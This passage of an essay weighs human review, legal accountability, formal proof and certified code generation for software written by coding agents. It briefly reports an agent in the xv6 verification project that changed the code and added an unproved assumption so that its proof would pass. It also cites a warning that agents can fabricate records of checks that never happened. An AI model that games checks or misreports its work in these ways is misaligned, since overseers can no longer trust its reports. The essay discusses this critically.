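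Jones supports the last step, the norm, with precedents. The industry no longer trusts ordinary developers to write their own cryptography, to manage memory by hand where safer methods exist, or to release software without automation. These precedents are real, but they are narrower than the forecast. Specialists still write and edit cryptographic code for other developers to use. Languages that manage memory automatically became trusted because they rule out certain mistakes by design, whereas a language model only makes mistakes less likely. Automated release systems replaced typing commands on live machines, but they accept changes from people as well as agents.

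## The case that a named person must answer for the code

Some engineers and lawyers would keep people responsible for critical software even if agents made fewer mistakes than people. When software kills someone, they argue, a person must be able to explain why it went into service, have something to lose if that decision was careless, and be able to pay compensation. A coding agent has no money or licence to lose, and no court can send it to prison. It can generate an explanation for a change, but it faces no penalty if the explanation is false.

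Warden's *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation* compares programming with construction. A structural engineer stamps the plans for a building and is personally responsible if a design fault brings it down. California began licensing civil engineers after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed about 400 people. Programmers have no such stamp, and the closest equivalent for most of them is the approval on a pull request, which, according to GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI*, "hard-wired accountability into modern software". Anthropic's automated reviewer comments on changes but cannot approve them, because approval is "still a human call" (*Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*).

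A company can pay compensation, and its managers can lose their jobs, without anyone having read the code. But whoever explains a failure has to know something about how the program works, so the argument for having humans read the code depends mostly on how much that person needs to understand.

### Tracing responsibility at StrongDM

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* applies the accountability argument to StrongDM, the access-control company whose team barred people from writing or reviewing code. If an error that no person saw causes the product to fail, the essay says, blame could fall on the engineers who designed the process, the supplier of the language model, or the company that sold the product. It argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. It says nobody at StrongDM read the code, wrote the tests or built the copies of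 outside services that the agents tested against.

The essay somewhat overstates the gap. People at StrongDM supplied the specifications and scenarios, so they decided what the software had to do. The company also sold the product under its own name, so a customer knows whom to sue. Finding out what went wrong would be harder. The essay's main concern is that after a failure nobody will know the cause or how to fix it, because the engineers stopped reading code years earlier.

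Customers face a similar difficulty before they buy. If they ask how the company made the software, the truthful answer is that agents wrote it, other agents tested it, and the satisfaction score passed a threshold. No industry standard defines what score is good enough. Sellers of AI-built products still use almost the same disclaimers as when engineers wrote and reviewed every line. These typically offer the software "as is" and limit the seller's liability, so a business customer could know which company was responsible and still recover very little.

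### European liability law

Such disclaimers will not work against injured people under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It counts software as a product and covers products that companies first sell or put into service from 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their injury or loss, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

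Suppose the anti-lock brake controller from the earlier example responds too slowly on ice, a driver is hurt as a result, and a court finds the controller defective. The car maker owes compensation whether an agent or an engineer wrote the change, and whether or not anyone read it. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not merely because its own reviewers looked carefully and missed it.

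The directive makes it risky to sell software that nobody can explain. Once a victim presents a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, which is easier if someone there understands the program.

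The directive does not distinguish human edits from agents' edits. For example, a firm that buys used drug pumps, rewrites their dosing software and resells them becomes liable as a manufacturer if the change is substantial. Broadly, a change is substantial if it alters the pump in a way the original maker had not foreseen and makes it more dangerous.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. A bank whose systems stop for a day cannot use it to recover lost income. StrongDM's customers are organisations, so their contracts, including the disclaimers, would still matter for most of their losses.

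### A signature on the product

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, comes closer to requiring a named person. From 11 December 2027, when most of its duties begin, manufacturers must issue a signed declaration that each product meets the requirements, giving the signatory's name and job title. The Act's list of "important" products includes software that manages privileged access, which is what StrongDM sells. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

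However, the person who signs need not have read the code. Manufacturers must carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security, but this requirement does not specify that a person must do the reviewing. Manufacturers must also document the design, the risks and the test results. The Act does not cover cars, medical devices or certified aircraft equipment, which have their own rules.

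One part of the Act, which requires manufacturers to report serious security problems, has applied since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. After learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, manufacturers have 24 hours to give an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A company will find those deadlines easier to meet if someone already knows the code, though an engineer could also start reading it, with an agent's help, once the problem appears.

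In *When the Vibes Are Off*, Kemper (2025), a lawyer and researcher, found that rules on risk assessment generally neither forbid companies to automate the assessment nor require a person to think it through, and that companies are judged on the outcome. Kemper warns that agents can also generate the paperwork, producing plausible records of checks that never took place. Kemper's further argument, that only manual review could make software secure, relied on the limits of 2025's models. Better models do not remove the danger of false records, however, and a person's signature on such a record gives no assurance that the checks were done.

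### Bookout v. Toyota

The United States has no general law on product security like the Cyber Resilience Act. It has rules for particular sectors, and injured people can sue for negligence or under product liability law. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the company took reasonable care, so a missing code review can count against it. In a product liability case, the court mainly asks whether the product was dangerously defective. Neither kind of law requires people to read a company's code, but a company that skips review may find it harder to defend itself.

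The best-known American case about faulty car software began in September 2007, when a 2005 Toyota Camry sped down an exit ramp in Oklahoma and hit an embankment. The driver, Jean Bookout, was badly hurt, and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and the jury had to decide claims of product liability and deceit, as the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Verdict Form* shows. Before the trial, Toyota said its electronics could not cause unintended acceleration in any real-world situation, Claims Journal (2013) reported.

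Michael Barr, a software expert working for the plaintiffs, had read the source code of the engine controller. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr describes leading seven engineers through it in a secure room in Maryland. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy that strongly criticised Toyota, reports that Barr spent more than 20 months on the review and wrote an 800-page report. Guards made sure nobody took paper in or out.

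Barr testified that one part of the program, known at the trial as Task X, controlled the throttle and also ran many of the failsafes. If Task X stopped, the car could lose throttle control and many of those failsafes at the same time. Another part, the watchdog, should have detected when a task stopped, but Barr said its design prevented it from doing so for any major task. He concluded that the failure of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash.

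In October 2013 the jury found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" and awarded $3 million. Toyota settled within hours, before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyer said the verdict rested partly on two long skid marks, which showed that Bookout had been braking. Barr's reading gave the jury an explanation that fitted the skid marks, though the verdict doesn't prove that Task X caused the crash.

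If nobody had been able to follow the code, the plaintiffs would have had the skid marks but no explanation of how the software could have failed. Toyota's engineers would also have struggled to find and repair the same fault in other cars. Reviewers need access to the code as much as they need skill. NASA engineers had examined parts of the code in 2010 without finding a flaw that explained the accelerations. Barr testified that they had limited time, lacked some of the code, and believed Toyota's incorrect statement that the 2005 Camry had hardware protection against memory errors.

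Barr read the code after the crash, so his work supports keeping critical code readable, not having someone read all of it before release. An expert today could use agents to search the code, personally check their findings, and answer questions about them under cross-examination. In *Firmware Forensics*, Barr also notes that a development team's list of known faults may be more useful in court than the source code. A software factory's records of instructions and test runs could be just as valuable if the company keeps them.

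The trial offered better support for reading code before release. Barr and a second expert, Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, criticised Toyota for having no peer code review and for not checking the source code of a second processor, which came from a supplier. Koopman testified that Toyota had taken some care but had fallen short of accepted practice for safety-critical systems. Such testimony gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep human review. That reason would weaken if careful companies came to rely on something else, because accepted practice would have changed. An expert might even criticise a company for letting engineers edit code by hand without running the edits through the agents' checks.

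### What insurers cover

Companies often rely on insurers to pay the compensation they owe. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of business liability policy, which goes further than the optional generative AI exclusion described earlier. Other insurers saw a market, and in 2025 Armilla, a start-up working with underwriters at Lloyd's of London, began selling cover for AI systems that perform worse than expected.

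When an insurance policy excludes a loss, the company is still liable and must pay out of its own funds. A small supplier of medical software might go bankrupt before its victims received anything. Insurers can therefore put pressure on companies that use coding agents even where the law does not.

These terms all concern the use of AI, and none treats a human edit as an added risk. Stanford Law School's essay adds that insurers have no category for software that agents wrote and tested without human review, which makes coverage for it hard to price. Until insurers have enough claims to compare, human review will probably reassure them more than a satisfaction score.

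### Sign-off in Linux and curl

Two open-source projects have gone further than the law by requiring the person responsible for code to read it. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, accepts code that agents helped to write. Every contribution must carry a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit the code under the project's licence. An agent may not add this line, because only a person can give a legal certification. The person who signs must also review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it, and should add a separate line naming the AI tool.

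The signature certifies where the code came from, not that it works. The duty to read the code comes from the additional rule, and maintainers cannot be sure whether a contributor has obeyed it. The record also marks the agent's help but not the human's edits, which is the opposite of what the forecast of distrust implies.

The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, take a similar position. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *A human in control* on daniel.haxx.se that they "stand for every bit of code we merge – as humans." He says the AI tools they use often find another problem or two after the human reviewers have finished. But he considers human reviews much better overall, and he wants to know how curl works so that he can find faults and make good design decisions. His post describes the team's practice and isn't a formal rule for contributors.

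The European directive exempts open-source software developed and supplied outside commercial activity, so fear of liability is unlikely to be the main reason for either project's policy. Both projects have to maintain their code for decades, so their maintainers need to understand it.

### Whether the person who answers must read

Monperrus accepts that an automated approval leaves an "accountability gap" when a change causes harm. He also concedes that agents can miss ethical problems, such as a change that collects more data than users would reasonably expect. But he argues that teams should deal with such problems when they set the requirements and when they monitor the software after release, rather than through compulsory review.

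The brake controller example partly supports his view. Whether the controller should wait for three readings is a decision about requirements, and a reviewer who sees only a 1 change to a 3 is in a poor position to make it. But moving the ethical decision to an earlier stage does not settle who answers for the finished product. Monperrus addresses that separately, in his exception for regulated code.

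In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) more completely separates responsibility for code from reading it. Osmani writes that the idea of a person reading every line "is over", but that people remain accountable because "you cannot page a model at 3am". In *Human judgment doesn't leave the software factory. It relocates*, Osmani (2026) says the owner's job is to choose the problem and the design, set the quality bar, decide which checks to trust, and judge when the evidence is good enough to release. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Osmani and two co-authors later called the question of whether a human read the code "an imprecise proxy" for what could go wrong and which check would catch it.

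People in other jobs already take responsibility for work they have not fully examined. A finance director signs a company's accounts without reading every invoice. The signature means something because the director understands the controls, can ask to see any invoice, and can refuse to sign. An engineer could take responsibility for the brake change in much the same way, by setting the requirement, studying braking tests on ice, and getting good evidence that the agent changed nothing else.

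But an owner who never reads the code can lose the ability to explain it. Osmani describes approving an agent's code for a favourites button after the tests passed, then finding a couple of days later that he could not explain how it worked. He had to go back through it step by step. That did little harm in a small application, but an engineer in the same position after a fatal crash would be responsible in name only. Osmani also limits his case against reading all the code, noting that most programmers are not "building rockets".

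Critics of a purely formal sign-off can therefore reply that it makes a scapegoat of a signer who has no means of judging the code. Osmani mentions a solo developer who ships about 40 changes a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. If each change had 100 lines, preparing to inspect one day's changes at Fagan's rate of 125 lines an hour would take 32 hours. A company that required one engineer to sign that many changes would have someone to blame, but the signature would provide almost no information about the code.

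A signer may lack authority as well as time. Warden points out that even at large companies, engineers don't have the authority to make critical safety decisions. An executive can overrule an engineer who objects, or replace one who resigns. Warden proposes that every project have a single owner who can veto decisions that affect safety. The company could still dismiss the owner, but a written record of the owner's objection would strengthen later lawsuits against the company.

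O'Reilly, the technical publisher, describes a team that makes each engineer responsible for their changes from start to finish, including any faults found after release. The team still expects engineers to understand every line an agent writes, so they should know the code they answer for. But it tells them not to rely on colleagues to catch their mistakes, which for critical software would remove the independent human check.

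The scapegoat objection is a reason to give the signer time, access to the code, the power to refuse, and evidence strong enough to justify leaving some of the code unread, but not a reason to make the signer read everything personally.

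## The case for replacing human reading with proof

An engineer who signs for code without reading all of it needs strong evidence that the unread parts are correct. Some computer scientists think mathematical proof can supply that evidence. They argue that once code has been proved correct, it no longer matters who wrote it or whether anyone has read it. One of them, Kleppmann (2025), writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it, and that he would then prefer that code to "handcrafted code (with all its artisanal bugs)". He expects programmers to ignore agents' code as they already ignore the machine code that a compiler produces.

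In formal verification, a person or an agent writes a proof that a program satisfies its specification, and a computer checks the proof. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not just the ones that somebody tests.

### A proof about one small function

Suppose the anti-lock brake controller keeps the latest speeds of the four wheels in a list, at positions 0 to 3, and a function called "lookup" fetches one of them. If the program asks for position 4, a careless function reads whatever sits in the next piece of memory and treats it as a wheel speed. A specification that rules this out has two parts, which apply to every list *a* and every whole number *i* from 0 upwards:

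- If *i* < length(*a*), then lookup(*a*, *i*) = *a*[*i*], the item at position *i*.
- If *i* ≥ length(*a*), then lookup(*a*, *i*) = none.

The function needs only one line: if *i* < length(*a*), return *a*[*i*]; otherwise return none. To prove it correct, we check two cases. The function returns *a*[*i*] when *i* is less than the length, and none when *i* equals or exceeds it. Both results match the specification and there are no other cases, so the function is correct for lists of any length.

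Suppose the programmer typed ≤ instead of <. Tests at positions 2 and 10 would still pass, but at position 4 the function would try to read an item that doesn't exist instead of returning none, as the specification requires. This version has no valid proof, so the checker will reject any proof it is given.

A proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. It doesn't have to find the proof, so it can be small. The core of such a checker, called the kernel, needs only a few thousand lines of code, according to *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* by Leonardo de Moura (2026), chief architect of the programming language and proof checker Lean. Users have to trust the kernel, but not the person or agent that wrote the proof.

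### seL4 and CompCert

Until recently, proofs of real software were too expensive for most companies, because for most systems the bugs cost less than the proof. The best-known example is the proof of seL4, a microkernel (the small central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). In 2009 seL4 had 8,700 lines of code, and Kleppmann reports that its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines. That is 23 lines of proof and half a day's work for every line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, and says that even makers of aircraft and medical devices rarely use them.

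CompCert is a verified compiler for the C programming language. A compiler bug can introduce errors into a program whose source code is correct, and a reviewer who reads only the source won't see them. CompCert has taken roughly 20 years to develop, as Kan, Kan and Ertel note in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026).

In 2011 Yang and colleagues tested C compilers, including CompCert, on large numbers of randomly generated programs. According to *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by the programmer kirancodes, the team found no bugs in the parts of CompCert that its developers had verified, but did find some in the unverified part that first processes the source code. This is good evidence for proof because the testers were outsiders who searched hard for faults.

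Agents can also write compilers without proofs. De Moura describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic's agents built in two weeks for under $20,000. *FM-Agent* (2026) lists 339 bugs in CCC, which appears to be the same compiler, and 111 of them made it generate incorrect code.

### Proofs that agents write

Kleppmann and de Moura both argue that agents will make proof affordable. A false step from a language model does little harm, because the proof checker rejects the step and the agent tries again. De Moura thinks this approach could cut the time needed to certify aircraft, cars and medical devices from years to weeks. He has a stake in the idea because he leads the Lean project, and no regulator has yet shown that it would accept such a timetable.

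In September 2025 the best model solved 38% of 4,006 small programming tasks in Lean, according to *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025). Within a year agents were completing much larger proofs. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), Paraskevopoulou had an agent prove one stage of a compiler correct, after experts had spent several months on a similar proof for a related stage. Kan and colleagues removed every proof from the core of Iris, a toolkit for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Their agent replaced them all, 79% at the first attempt. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified existing encryption code without changing it.

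*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes the largest of these projects. The two MIT researchers used agents to verify xv6, a working 6,657-line operating-system kernel that universities use for teaching.

| Source | What agents proved | Size | Time | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraskevopoulou | One stage of a compiler | 7,800 lines of proof | About 96 hours | A similar proof to adapt, and guidance |
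| Kan and colleagues | The core of Iris | 4,257 theorems | About 380 hours of model time | The statement of every theorem |
| *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* | An encryption library | The whole library, except versions tuned for particular processors | 11.4 hours, at a cost of $467 | The top-level specifications and a library of trusted facts |
| Kaashoek and Zeldovich | The xv6 kernel and several small programs | 1.27 million lines of proof | 102 days | The overall plan and 160,000 words of instructions |

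Kaashoek and Zeldovich put in at most about 200 person-days, compared with more than 4,000 for seL4. Their model subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting the computers. Nobody has to read the proof, which has about 190 lines for every line of the kernel. That is far more than seL4's 23, partly because the proof also covers the compiled machine code and the small programs. The work also exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

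Each time the researchers changed the kernel's source code, an agent repaired the whole proof within several hours. Repairs this fast would remove much of the reason to distrust human edits. If the drug pump software in the earlier example had a proof, its maker could find out within a day whether an edited version still met the specification, regardless of whether a person or an agent made the edit. The xv6 proof also applies to the finished program, so if a build script secretly altered that program, as in XZ Utils, the proof would no longer match it.

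The agents still needed expert help. They were poor at finding the right concepts for organising a proof, and several times they worked for days without progress. One missed a bug in xv6, changed the code and added an unproved assumption so that its proof would succeed.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without expert help on 43 software projects, with ready-made specifications and 90 minutes for each. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, wrote and fully proved the code for 27 of them. Newer models would probably finish more. In a few cases, agents replaced an efficient method with a slower one that was easier to prove correct. That might not be acceptable in a brake controller that has to respond a hundred times a second.

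### Faults that proofs did not cover

De Moura's main example of a verified program is lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib that agents wrote and proved in Lean. Kirancodes had an agent attack it with 105 million generated inputs. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. A tiny file labeled as containing an enormous amount of data crashed the archive-opening code, which nobody had verified. The same kind of file could make Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program uses, write past the end of a block of memory.

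Unverified code caused more serious trouble in two encryption libraries that Cryspen describes as formally verified. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities in them, nine of which were in unverified code. One made the messaging app Signal fail to decrypt some data. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, later counted 16 vulnerabilities across six projects, and its *The Verification Facade* (2026) says they included wrong specifications and false proofs. Cryspen replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code itself, according to the firm's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs". Whoever is right, a buyer cannot tell from the label "formally verified" which parts of a product have proofs.

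Proofs about a physical device also rely on a mathematical model of its hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the standard model of the RISC-V processor design and found a fault in it. They also found that the xv6 kernel would have failed on hardware that followed the official design. Its developers had tested it only on an emulator, a program that imitates a processor, and the emulator's default settings differed from that design. A proof of the brake controller would need assumptions about the wheel sensors too, and a worn sensor might not satisfy them.

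Even the checking software can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept an absurdly short proof of a theorem that took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove. When a program requested a piece of text at an impossibly distant position, Lean's logic gave an empty text but its compiled code returned the whole text, and anything can be proved from such a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. The proof used an option that made it depend on the compiler, and Lean's command for listing a proof's assumptions revealed this. Lean's developers fixed the bug within five days. Programmers have also written several independent kernels for Lean, and a disagreement between two of them about a proof exposes a bug that neither would reveal alone (Lean, 2026).

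Specifications can also leave out timing. The one for "lookup" does, so a version that took an hour would satisfy it. Likewise, the main xv6 theorem limits what the system may display but does not require it to display anything. A brake controller that never did anything would satisfy a specification that only forbade releasing the brakes unnecessarily. Timing also matters in encryption code, because an attacker can sometimes work out a secret key from small differences in how long the code takes to run. De Moura says a proof can rule this out if the specification requires constant timing and the proof language can describe it. But Trail of Bits points out that most programming languages give programmers no way to ask for constant timing, and until recently a compiler could undo a programmer's efforts to achieve it.

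### Reading specifications instead of code

If people stop reading code because it has a proof, someone still has to decide whether the specification is right. In *breaking provably correct leftpad*, Plant tested several verified versions of a simple function that adds characters to the left of a text until it reaches a given length. When the test extended a single musical symbol to ten characters, the Lean version added nine and the Java version added eight, because Java counts that symbol as two. Both had valid proofs, but the proofs used different definitions of length. Hillel Wayne, whose article about the verified versions prompted the test, replied that "correct" in this field always means "conforms to a certain specification under certain assumptions".

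A short specification is easy to read but may leave a lot out. The main theorem about lean-zip is four lines long and states that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. Lean-zip passed zlib's existing tests, so it does more than the theorem requires, but a reviewer could not learn that from the theorem alone.

Specifications are not always much shorter than the code. To understand the main xv6 theorem in full, a reviewer would have to read 4,627 lines of definitions and about 21,000 lines describing the processor, compared with 6,657 lines for the kernel itself. Most of those lines describe hardware, and other projects could reuse them. A reviewer who already trusted the hardware descriptions would have about 1,600 lines left to read, roughly a quarter of the kernel's length. De Moura suggests making review easier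 by writing a simple, slow program that is obviously correct and having an agent prove that the fast version always gives the same results.

Experts can overlook a bad specification. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich learned that their theorem about surviving power cuts assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart, so it guaranteed nothing about files that users had saved. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full. The checker correctly accepted the proof, which was valid for the theorem as written.

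Agents can write specifications as well. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes agents that turn a requirement in ordinary language into code, a formal specification and a proof. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable such specifications are by giving Claude Opus 4.8 real problems from open-source projects. About a quarter of its fixes that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. The model solved 85% of the problems without a formal specification and 95% when given a correct one, but it did no better than 85% when it had to write its own. Only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other language models, and most of those that failed covered only part of the required behaviour.

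Better models will probably write better specifications, but it would still matter that the specification is written independently of the code. An agent that misreads a requirement can put the same mistake into both, then prove that the two agree. An agent also cannot work out a requirement that nobody has told it about. De Moura adds that a specification for a medical device or a voting system involves value judgments, and that writing it formally makes them easier to inspect but doesn't settle them.

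Companies may also be tempted to weaken a specification when a proof fails just before a release, because that may be the quickest way to make the proof succeed. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that this is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary engineering judgment, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as strictly as changes to code. A second engineer would then still review the fix to the brake controller, but in the specification, where the required number of readings changes from 1 to 3.

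## Certified code generators, whose output nobody reviews or edits by hand

At some makers of aircraft software, engineers already draw the software as a diagram, called a model, and review changes to the model instead of the source code. A certified program, known as a qualified code generator, turns the model into source code that nobody has to read or is allowed to edit by hand. This is the closest precedent for both ending human review of critical code and distrusting human edits.

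### From a model to C code

Ansys sells SCADE Suite, a set of tools for designing control software, to companies in aviation, rail and nuclear power. The suite's code generator, KCG, translates models into C code. KCG also has a certificate for car software, so an engineer could use it for an anti-lock brake controller.

The engineer would draw one block that compares a wheel's speed with the car's, another that counts how many suspicious readings have arrived in a row, and a third that releases the brake when the count reaches a set limit. Lines would carry values from one block to the next. A hundred times a second, the controller would read its sensors, calculate every block once and send out its commands.

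The model doesn't include the order for calculating the blocks, so KCG works it out from the lines. The counter uses the result of the comparison, so the comparison has to come first. If two blocks each needed the other's result in the same cycle, no order would work, and KCG would generate no code. It would also generate no code if the counter had no starting value, or if a line carried a speed into a block that takes a true or false input.

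According to Ansys' *Efficient Verification of Safe Space Software* (2026), the modelling language leaves out features that cause many faults in C. A model cannot allocate more memory while it runs, repeat a step without limit, or read past the end of a list, the danger in the "lookup" function. An ordinary compiler then turns the C code into machine code for the controller's processor.

### What qualification demands

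Under DO-178C, the aviation standard, a team must qualify a tool if it uses the tool to skip, shorten or automate a check and doesn't verify its output. A companion standard, DO-330, sets five levels of qualification. The level required depends on how critical the software is and what a faulty tool could do to it. KCG could insert a fault into an aircraft's software, so for level A software it needs the strictest level, TQL-1. A testing tool needs a lower level because it could miss a fault but not insert one.

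Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* (2023) lists the evidence behind KCG's qualification. Ansys had to plan the work, specify what KCG must do, define the modelling language, and record KCG's exact version and the computers used to build it. Ansys also gives customers a list of KCG's unresolved defects. Certification authorities can inspect the rest of the evidence at Ansys, including KCG's source code and test cases.

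Testing a code generator this thoroughly is expensive. In their 2016 paper *Building Trust in a Model-Based Automatic Code Generator*, Taft, Richa and Toom cite estimates of hundreds of hours of work per thousand lines of the tool. They put the cost for a tool of 100,000 lines at about $5 million. At the time, KCG was the only commercial model-based generator to have reached TQL-1. Taft's employer, AdaCore, was trying to qualify a rival by a cheaper method, so it had some interest in presenting the usual method as expensive.

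A code generator is hard to test largely because it changes the model in several stages, and engineers would normally have to construct special inputs to test each stage alone. AdaCore instead placed automatic checkers between the stages and ran whole models through the tool. For example, when a block that multiplies a signal by a constant enters a stage, the checker confirms that the stage outputs a multiplication of the right signal by the right constant. Models can contain more than a hundred kinds of block, most with many variants.

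Each customer must also qualify the tool for its own project, and the qualification applies to only one version. Denney and Fischer point out in *Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* that a customer who upgrades the tool mid-project loses the qualification.

### What people still review

For hand-written code, reviewers have to confirm that the source code matches the detailed design and the software's architecture, follows the coding standard, can be tested, traces back to the requirements, and is accurate and consistent. These are six separate objectives in DO-178C, and KCG's qualification covers all of them. People still review much of the work around the code:

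| What the team must check | How it checks when it uses KCG |
|---|---|
| Requirements in ordinary language | People review them |
| The model | People review it, and simulations test it against the requirements |
| Test cases | People review them |
| C code from KCG | Nobody reviews it, but the team confirms that KCG reported no errors |
| Connections to hand-written code | People review them |
| Speed and memory use | The team analyses them and can confirm them by measurement |
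| Machine code | The team tests it on the real processor |

Certified generators save money on verification, which Ansys says can take up to 80% of the budget for highly critical software. *Efficient Verification of Safe Avionics Software with DO-178C Objectives Using SCADE Suite* estimates that the company's tools halve the total cost of level A software. These are a seller's figures, but they show why a company would accept strict conditions in return for an exemption from reviewing the generated code.

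### Why one edit ends the exemption

One condition is that "modification of the SCADE generated code is not allowed", as Ansys puts it. KCG's qualification is evidence only that the code KCG produced matches the model. If an engineer opened the C code for the brake controller and changed the 1 to a 3, the qualification would no longer cover that code, and the team would have to check it against the six objectives itself.

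The edit would also add testing work. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A team can measure this coverage on the model, because KCG's design guarantees that full coverage of the model means full coverage of the code. The edit would void that guarantee, so the team would have to measure coverage on the code directly. The next time anyone ran KCG, it would also overwrite the edit, changing the 3 back to a 1.

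If the engineer changes the limit in the model instead, KCG generates new code and the exemption still applies, but the team has to review the new model and repeat the affected tests.

The European standard for space software similarly applies its ordinary coding requirements to generated code unless the supplier shows that nobody needs to modify the code by hand. Generated code that someone edits must therefore meet the same requirements as hand-written code.

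### NASA's rules for generated code

NASA allows hand edits to generated code, but revision D of its software engineering requirements says project managers must set out "policies and procedures for making manual changes." They must also track the model, the generated code, and any modifications to that code.

According to guidance for an earlier revision, engineers don't usually edit generated code, so that they can regenerate it without losing anything. If a project expects to edit the code, NASA wants a procedure for carrying each edit into the next generated version. The guidance includes a lesson from the International Space Station, whose developers used a generator called MatrixX. Poor control over versions of the tool and its output, or a lack of testing, could cause serious problems, and hand edits could make them worse.

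Since revision C, NASA has also required projects to verify generated code by the same standards and processes as hand-written code. Denney and Fischer wrote in 2009 that most generators are not qualified, so mission-critical code from them still needs review. By some estimates, half of all NASA projects were then using one popular unqualified generator for at least some of their code.

Reviewers find this code hard to read, and they can't see some mistakes in the model either. Common modelling languages have no way to state whether an altitude is in feet or metres, so a generator will copy a mix-up of units into the code. Denney and Fischer built AutoCert, a tool that proves properties such as the consistent use of coordinate systems and writes a report to guide human reviewers through the code.

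In NASA's *Guidebook on Model-Based Software Engineering and Auto-Generated Code*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Schumann and colleagues (2018) advise engineers never to modify generated code. They also advise against reviewing it by hand, because it can be unreadable. For example, a variable called "altitude_0127" may have nothing to do with the altitude in the model. They recommend automatic analysis tools instead.

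Engineers often ignore the advice not to edit generated code by hand. In a survey of 114 people who had worked with such models, a third of those who answered said their projects had modified generated code by hand after development. Sixty percent had found bugs in generated code, and 83% had found them in models.

In records from one NASA mission, the number of fixes per file varied with the kind of code generator. Newly written files of hand-written C code needed an average of 3.55 fixes each, and files generated from diagrams of the software's behaviour needed 3.73. Files generated from lists of commands and measurements needed only 0.25, but they described data structures and contained no behaviour that could be wrong. Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues had no information on what caused the fixes, so some may have corrected mistakes in the diagrams rather than in the generator.

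### Paris metro line 14

Line 14, a driverless railway in Paris that opened in October 1998, shows how well unread code can perform when it is generated from proven models. Matra, which built the line's control system, developed the safety-critical software with the B method. In this method, engineers start with an abstract model of what the software must do and add detail in steps, proving at each step that the new model still does what the previous one required. A tool then translated the final model into the programming language Ada.

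Jean-Raymond Abrial, who devised the method, gave the figures in a 2006 conference paper. The models were 115,000 lines long and produced 86,000 lines of Ada. They required 27,800 proofs, of which software found about 92%. People guided the rest, which took about seven months of one person's time. Matra did no unit tests, which check each small part of a program separately, but it still tested the whole system, and the software passed all of those tests.

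ClearSy, which sells tools for the B method, reported in 2007 that the software was still at version 1.0 and that nobody had found a bug in it since the proofs were finished. Nine years of daily service without a known bug is strong evidence, even from a company with an interest in the result. But the method needed precise models, and somebody still had to check that they described a safe railway. The engineers also guarded against errors introduced by the compiler or the hardware, using a coding technique on the safety computers that could detect them.

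### How programmers stopped reading compiler output

IBM released FORTRAN, the first widely used compiler, in 1957. Programmers then mostly wrote machine instructions themselves or used a notation close to them. John Backus, who led the FORTRAN team, later recalled that many programmers doubted a program could write instructions as efficient as theirs. His team therefore worked hardest on making the compiled programs fast.

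Early programmers also patched the machine code of finished programs, because recompiling meant waiting for time on a shared computer. The next compilation erased the patch unless someone had also corrected the source. As computers became faster, patching lost its main advantage. Programmers gained confidence in compilers because heavy use exposed their faults, and new debugging tools could trace an error to a line of source code.

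Generators that work from models met similar resistance. *The continuing debate on automatic code generation* (Wilson, 2002) quotes a marketing executive at a software tools company who said programmers found it "a little scary" to draw diagrams and expect the right code to come out.

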